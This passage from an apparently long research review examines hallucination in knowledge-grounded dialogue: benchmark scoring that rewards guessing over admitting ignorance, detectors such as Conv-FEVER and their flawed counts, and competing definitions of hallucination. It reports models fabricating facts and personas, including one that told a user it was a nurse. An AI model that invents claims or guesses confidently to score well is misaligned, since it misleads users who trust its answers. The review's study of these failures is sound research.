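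Zhao and colleagues reduced such errors by running a separate sentiment classifier on each review sentence and adding the result in plain words, such as "ambience is great", before the model wrote the reply. Human raters used a five-point scale to score how accurately the replies conveyed the reviewers' sentiment. GPT-2 scored 3.20, barely more than the 3.13 for quoting one relevant sentence at random. The best model, T5 with the added sentiment results, scored 3.98, and human replies scored 4.50. The same model nearly matched human replies on whether the reply addressed the right subject, scoring 4.67 to their 4.77.

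These ratings came from tests with gold snippets, so errors in selecting snippets can't explain the gap in sentiment. The team also tested the system with automatically selected snippets, which lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap, only from 10.8 to 10.2. Automating the earlier steps as well made almost no further difference. Selection was still the weakest step before the reply, but writing the reply was probably the bigger problem on this task.

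### Questions nobody can answer

None of this work covers the common case where neither the booking software nor the documents can answer a question. In the 2020 paper, Kim and colleagues assumed that one or the other could handle every turn. Suppose a guest asks whether the pool is heated, and no FAQ entry mentions it. By the definition of $f_1$, the question gets a 0 and goes to the booking software, which can't answer it either. If the detector sends it to the FAQ branch by mistake, a selector that always takes the best match will pass on an irrelevant entry, perhaps the pool's opening hours, and the model will write a reply from that.

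The crowdworkers started from subjects that the FAQs covered, so the test had no questions that the FAQs couldn't answer. A system could get a perfect score without being able to say that it didn't know. One reply in the paper came close to declining to answer. When a user asked about smoking at the Allenbell hotel, the model without the snippet replied "Please contact us for more information". That was unhelpful because the FAQ described the hotel as non-smoking, but it would have been a good reply if the FAQ hadn't covered smoking.

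The competition's scoring also favoured an attempt over silence. A system that failed to flag a question got 0 for it, while even the worst possible reply got 1 on the five-point scale. This was reasonable when every question had an answer, but it is the kind of incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for persistent hallucination. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always has the higher expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is

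$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. Take a model that is 80% sure the pool is heated. Under the usual scoring, answering is worth 0.8 points on average. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so answering is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

Kalai and his co-authors add that retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. This problem resembles the one in the Alexa work, but they cite other retrieval studies there, so an influence isn't documented.

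The reply model can indicate that a search failed only if its input contains some sign of the failure. In the 2020 pipeline, the BERT selector computes a probability that each snippet is relevant, but the reply model receives only the text of the selected snippets, so it cannot distinguish a snippet that barely passed from a near-certain match. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loss of information in current search agents, where the next component typically gets the query, the results and the answer, but not the earlier uncertainty about whether the results were sufficient.

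A test can also withhold information the model needs. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) hides some of the documents, or part of the question, and has the model work out what is missing and ask for it. A similar test on the hotel data could delete the entry that answers a question and check whether the system detects that it is missing.

### Agents that call tools and ask questions

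Hakkani-Tür's group at Illinois now works on agents that use tools to fetch information and act. *Can a Single Model Master Both Multi-turn Conversations and Tool Use?* (Acikgoz, Greer and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote with eight others, introduces CoALM, a set of models that can both hold a conversation and call APIs. In the training examples, the model reasons about whether to call an API, makes the call, reads the result, and reasons again before it replies. This resembles the 2020 sequence of detecting, selecting and replying, but the paper traces the format to ReAct, a method from other researchers that mixes reasoning with actions.

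On MultiWOZ, the smallest CoALM model completed 51.6% of tasks, compared with 19.9% for a Llama model of the same size. At 70 billion parameters the difference was much smaller, with CoALM at 69.4% and Llama at 67.6%. Later papers on tool use cite CoALM, including *From Failure to Mastery* (2026), *From State to Action* (2026) and *StateAlign* (2026). These citations show that the researchers knew the work, which is weaker evidence of influence than a team building its system on the DSTC9 data.

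In her August 2026 slides, Hakkani-Tür gives CoALM as an example of training a model to imitate a stronger one, and notes that such models have trouble generalising. ToolRL, a later method she co-authored, instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the right tool, parameter names and values. An agent earns the reward for looking up parking at the right restaurant, but the reward doesn't cover what the agent then tells the user, which is where the noodle bar reply went wrong. She describes the accuracy of these tool-using models as "still too low".

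In another of her recent papers, *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. The reward has one part for using the required format and another for the quality of the question, as judged by a language model. Success on MultiWOZ rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above the 44.1% of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that is now several generations old. The reward didn't include completing the task, so the improvement suggests that many of the original failures came from acting on guesses about what the user wanted.

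*AgentHabit* (2026) sorts agents by how they handle such gaps. The categories range from agents that ask and wait for a reply to agents that treat unsupported information as established. SpeakRL makes an agent more likely to ask, which works when the user has the missing information, such as which hotel they meant, but not when the agent needs to know whether the hotel's pool is heated.

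## Measuring and detecting hallucinated replies

Much of what people say in casual chat makes no checkable claim, so Santhanam and colleagues judged GPT-2's replies in two stages. In the first, three crowdworkers per reply saw the conversation but not the snippet, and rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate the reply was and how much it needed verifying. The team dropped replies that scored below 3. In the second stage, raters saw the snippet and judged the remaining replies for consistency and hallucination.

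In the team's tennis example, two people are talking about Andy Murray, and one asks who the other likes best. A reply that calls Federer the best is an opinion, so it goes no further than the first stage. "Rafael Nadal is my favorite of the Big Four" is partly an opinion, but it also implies that Nadal is one of the four, which the snippet confirms. The Djokovic reply counts as both hallucinated and consistent, so the study's two main figures overlap, and a reply that adds an unsupported fact can still raise a model's consistency score.

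### Model size and the source of the snippet

The team generated replies to 100 conversations in each of 36 settings, combining four sizes of GPT-2, three sources of knowledge and three ways of choosing tokens. Of the 3,600 replies, 2,781 were appropriate. Of those, 33% were non-verifiable, which left 1,869 for the second stage, or about 52 per setting.

The team took knowledge from three sources. The first was the gold snippet. The second was the Wikipedia sentence closest in meaning to the conversation, found by nearest-neighbour search. The third was Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a ready-made model that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for a match to the last turn. The team also used three methods to choose tokens. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens, beam search keeps the five most probable partial replies, and the third method samples the first five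 tokens and then switches to beam search.

Hallucination ranged from 3.2%, for the largest model with gold snippets, to 43.2%, for the smallest with DPR passages. Santhanam and colleagues concluded that larger models hallucinate less. Averaging their figures over the three ways of choosing tokens gives a more mixed picture:

| Source of knowledge | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
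| Gold snippet | 19.5% | 14.6% | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 26.4% | 19.2% | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| DPR | 37.6% | 30.9% | 26.5% | 26.8% |

With gold snippets, each increase in model size improved the results. With nearest-neighbour search, the medium model did best, and with DPR, the results improved only up to the large model. An assistant has to search for its snippets, so the results for these two search methods are closer to actual use.

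Some improvement in those rows may not show up in the labels. If the search fetches an irrelevant passage and the model instead states a true fact from its weights, the reply counts as hallucinated, just as an invented one would. A larger model probably has more true facts to draw on when this happens.

The samples are also small. The 43.2% is 16 replies out of 37, with a rough 95% interval of 29% to 59%, and the 3.2% is about two replies out of 61. The raters often disagreed, too. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 for consistency and 0.21 for hallucination. The steady fall with gold snippets and the large gap between gold snippets and DPR are probably real, but most comparisons between individual settings are too noisy to rely on.

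### Training a detector on spoiled replies

Checking replies by hand is slow, so the team also built an automatic detector. Nobody had labelled dialogue data to train one on, and the team made its own, called Conv-FEVER. It took 68,957 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia as consistent examples and spoiled them in several ways to get inconsistent ones:

- Random pairing replaces the reply or the snippet with one from another conversation.
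- Negation adds a "not" to the reply or the snippet. A reply saying that restrictions on commercial use of the internet were lifted around 1995 now says they "weren't lifted".
- Entity swapping changes a name or date that the reply shares with the snippet or the conversation. If 1995 becomes 1971 in the snippet, the original reply no longer matches it.

This produced 318,937 inconsistent examples, more than four for every consistent one. The detector was a BERT model that the team trained first on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, and then on Conv-FEVER. Its input was the snippet and the reply, without the conversation.

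For a cleaner test, three annotators at Amazon labelled replies from the smallest GPT-2 with gold snippets. They agreed much better than the crowdworkers had, at 0.80 for consistency and 0.86 for hallucination. Of 1,000 replies, 584 passed the first stage. The detector had an F1 score of 88.0 on the consistent replies but caught only 4.6% of the inconsistent ones. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's calls that are right, with recall, the share of cases it finds.

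The paper's text divides the 584 replies into 502 consistent and 82 inconsistent, which doesn't fit its own results. A detector that calls nearly everything consistent should be right about as often as replies are consistent, or 86% of the time with 502. The paper reports 78.7%. Its percentages do fit a split of 455 and 129, with the detector flagging seven replies and getting six of them right:

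$$\frac{6}{129} \approx 4.6\%, \qquad \frac{454}{455} \approx 99.8\%, \qquad \frac{454}{454+123} \approx 78.7\%.$$

The first two fractions are the recall on inconsistent and on consistent replies, and the third is the precision on consistent ones. These counts are reconstructed because the paper doesn't give them, but they also match the recall figures for the other detectors it tested. Perhaps the team treated partly correct replies differently in the text and in the results.

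A program that always answered "consistent" would find all 455 consistent replies and wrongly accept the other 129. Its score would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 455}{2 \times 455 + 129} \approx 87.6\%,$$

almost the same as the trained detector's 88.0. Under the 502 and 82 in the text, it would score 92.4 and beat the detector. The high F1 score is therefore no evidence that the detector works.

The same reconstruction gives counts for two of the alternatives, FactCC and ALBERT. Other researchers had trained FactCC on news text corrupted in similar ways. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was trained on MNLI, a general dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

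| Detector | Inconsistent replies caught, of 129 | Consistent replies wrongly flagged, of 455 |
|---|---|---|
| Conv-FEVER detector | 6 | 1 |
| FactCC | 53 | 123 |
| ALBERT trained on MNLI | 120 | 259 |

None of these would be much use to an assistant. ALBERT caught nearly every inconsistent reply, but only by flagging about two thirds of all replies, partly because it handled small talk poorly. When a reply said "I love Pecan pie" and then accurately repeated what the snippet said about serving it, ALBERT classified the reply as not enough information, which the team counted as "inconsistent". The Conv-FEVER detector correctly accepted that reply, but it also accepted one that dated the film *Taxi* to 2005, when the snippet gave 2004 for *Taxi* and 2005 for a different film.

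### Why made-up errors transfer poorly

Conv-FEVER's errors are mostly contradictions or complete mismatches, but the Djokovic reply takes a name from the snippet and adds a plausible fact. None of the three methods produces errors like this, so a detector could learn to spot every error they do produce and still miss this one. On the crowdworkers' labels, the detector's F1 score for inconsistent replies was zero in six of the twelve settings with gold snippets, and between 22 and 54 in every setting with DPR. Inconsistent replies were more common with DPR, which by itself raises the score, but a reply paired with an irrelevant passage also resembles Conv-FEVER's randomly paired examples.

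CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to detect hallucination. They had the language model Llama 2 write 924 replies in conversations from Conv-FEVER, and annotators marked the unsupported words. They also made artificial errors by editing the snippets so that the human replies no longer matched. On Llama's own errors, probes trained on such errors reached an F1 score of 0.94, and probes trained on the artificial ones reached 0.83. The second score is only slightly better than random guessing at the best rate, which scored 0.79 because 70% of the replies contained a hallucination. Using only the probability Llama assigned to its own reply, a simple measure of confidence, scored 0.81.

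Training examples can also be modelled on real errors. In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) had people identify the ways that chatbots hallucinate, then altered replies to imitate those errors. Their dataset parallels Conv-FEVER, but there is no evidence that one led to the other.

### Whether opinions count

Another weakness of Conv-FEVER is that it assumes the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia are consistent with their snippets. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, found only 20.9% of those replies faithful. In an earlier audit by much of the same group, *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), two linguists labeled 200 of the replies and marked 62% as wholly or partly hallucinated.

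These figures depend on a stricter definition of hallucination than the Amazon team's. Both studies count opinions, feelings and personal experiences that the snippet does not support, whereas the Amazon team set such remarks aside. In one Wizard conversation, a speaker says they love to surf and describes riding a wave in the snippet's words. The reply is a partial hallucination under the strict definition, but the Amazon team would check only the description of the wave, which the snippet supports.

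The difference in definitions answers only part of the objection. According to the audit, about half of the hallucinations were subjective. Removing them from the 62% would leave roughly 30% of replies with other unsupported content, although that includes questions and acknowledgements as well as facts. Later in the surfing conversation, the same speaker says that good waves are mainly in the Pacific, while the snippet mentions only "the ocean". That is an unsupported fact under either definition, but Conv-FEVER's method would label the reply consistent. A detector trained on many such examples learns to accept added facts, which may be another reason it missed almost all of GPT-2's.

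Researchers at Google and elsewhere had noticed the same risk. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) limited the consistent examples in their training set to Wizard replies that had no first-person pronouns and took at least a quarter of their words from the snippet. This removes most opinions but favours replies that copy. That matters because, in their tests, existing measures tended to reject supported replies in fresh wording and accept unsupported ones that reused the snippet's words.

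The definition of hallucination greatly affects the measured rate. In the audit, 81.2% of GPT-2's replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were hallucinated, compared with at most 22.2% in any of the Amazon team's settings with gold snippets. Both studies used the same family of models and the same source of conversations, so most of the gap probably comes from what each counted as hallucination and from the Amazon team's first-stage filter.

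There is a good case for the strict definition when the speaker is a machine. One model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia falsely told a user "I'm a nurse", and the Amazon team's list of non-verifiable replies includes one in which a model says it lives in the Arctic. Ignoring a preference for Federer seems reasonable, but an invented career could lead a user to trust medical advice. For the FaithDial dataset, people rewrote the Wizard replies to remove such claims. For example, the surfer becomes a bot that says it can't surf. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from a T5 model trained on the original conversations and in 23.2% of those from one trained on the rewritten conversations.

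The rewritten data also reduced hallucination on Topical-Chat from 71.4% to 41.0%, but raters found the replies less cooperative and less engaging. The people who wrote Topical-Chat could draw on personal knowledge, so many of its departures from the text were by design.

Other researchers have used different rules for what counts as hallucinated. CH-Wang and colleagues ignored an opinion if the rest of the reply used the snippet, but marked a reply as hallucinated if it contained only opinion. *TRUE* (2022), which combines several datasets to compare automatic checks, leaves out personal replies from one dialogue dataset but counts every unsupported sentence in another as inconsistent. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, proposed automatically removing opinions, suggestions and agreement before checking the remaining sentences.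 This is close to the Amazon team's first stage, but Kamei and colleagues don't cite the 2021 study, so it is a parallel rather than a known influence.

### Later benchmarks and judges

The clearest citation of the study is in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which describes Conv-FEVER and reuses the tennis conversation to illustrate two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as in a reply that merges two players into "Roger Nadal". An extrinsic hallucination, such as the Djokovic reply, can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. This distinction clears up the original study's awkward double label, because an extrinsic hallucination doesn't contradict the snippet. Ji and colleagues add that a system's contradiction of its own earlier replies can also count as an intrinsic hallucination.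 Conv-FEVER's detector couldn't have found such contradictions because its input left out the conversation.

*FaithDial* cites Conv-FEVER as one of several tests of grounding, and a larger benchmark then grew out of FaithDial's conversations. In *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the researchers had language models reply to those conversations with the correct snippet supplied. They do not cite the Amazon study, so its link to their work is indirect at most. GPT-4o, now several generations old, hallucinated in 2.77% of its replies and in 11.7% of whole conversations. If each reply has the same chance $h$ of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in $n$ replies is

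$$1 - (1-h)^n.$$

With $h = 0.0277$ and the benchmark's average of 4.48 replies per conversation, this gives about 11.8%, very close to the measured figure. So even when the error rate per reply is low, users can often encounter an error in a long conversation. Comparing the 2.77% with the similar 3.2% for the largest GPT-2 in 2021 means little, because the replies, definitions and judges were all different.

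Those rates came from HalluJudge, a language model that Luo and colleagues trained on their own benchmark. On the benchmark's test set, HalluJudge averaged an F1 score of 84.9 over hallucinated and sound replies, compared with 80.2 for the best version of GPT-4. But GPT-4 had produced the test labels with the help of a sound reference reply, and HalluJudge was trained on labels made the same way, so its lead may partly reflect training to reproduce such labels. Most models were also better at detecting hallucinations that GPT-4 had written on request than ones that arose in ordinary replies, much as Conv-FEVER's results would suggest.

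Topical-Chat has also been used to test such judges. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) cite the dataset and compare ChatGPT's ratings of replies with human ratings. On whether a reply drew on its snippet, the correlation between the two was 0.36 when ChatGPT gave only a number and 0.73 when it first analysed the reply. A second measure, based on the replies' rankings, rose less, from 0.58 to 0.69.

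Asking a model to reason before it judges a reply does not always help. When CH-Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT decide whether Llama's replies to the Conv-FEVER conversations were fully supported, its F1 score was 0.74 when it answered directly and 0.51 when it reasoned first. This task differs from rating Topical-Chat replies, since a reply can draw on its snippet and still add something false. Developers need to catch such additions, so a judge that does well on Topical-Chat's ratings could still be a poor check on an assistant's replies.
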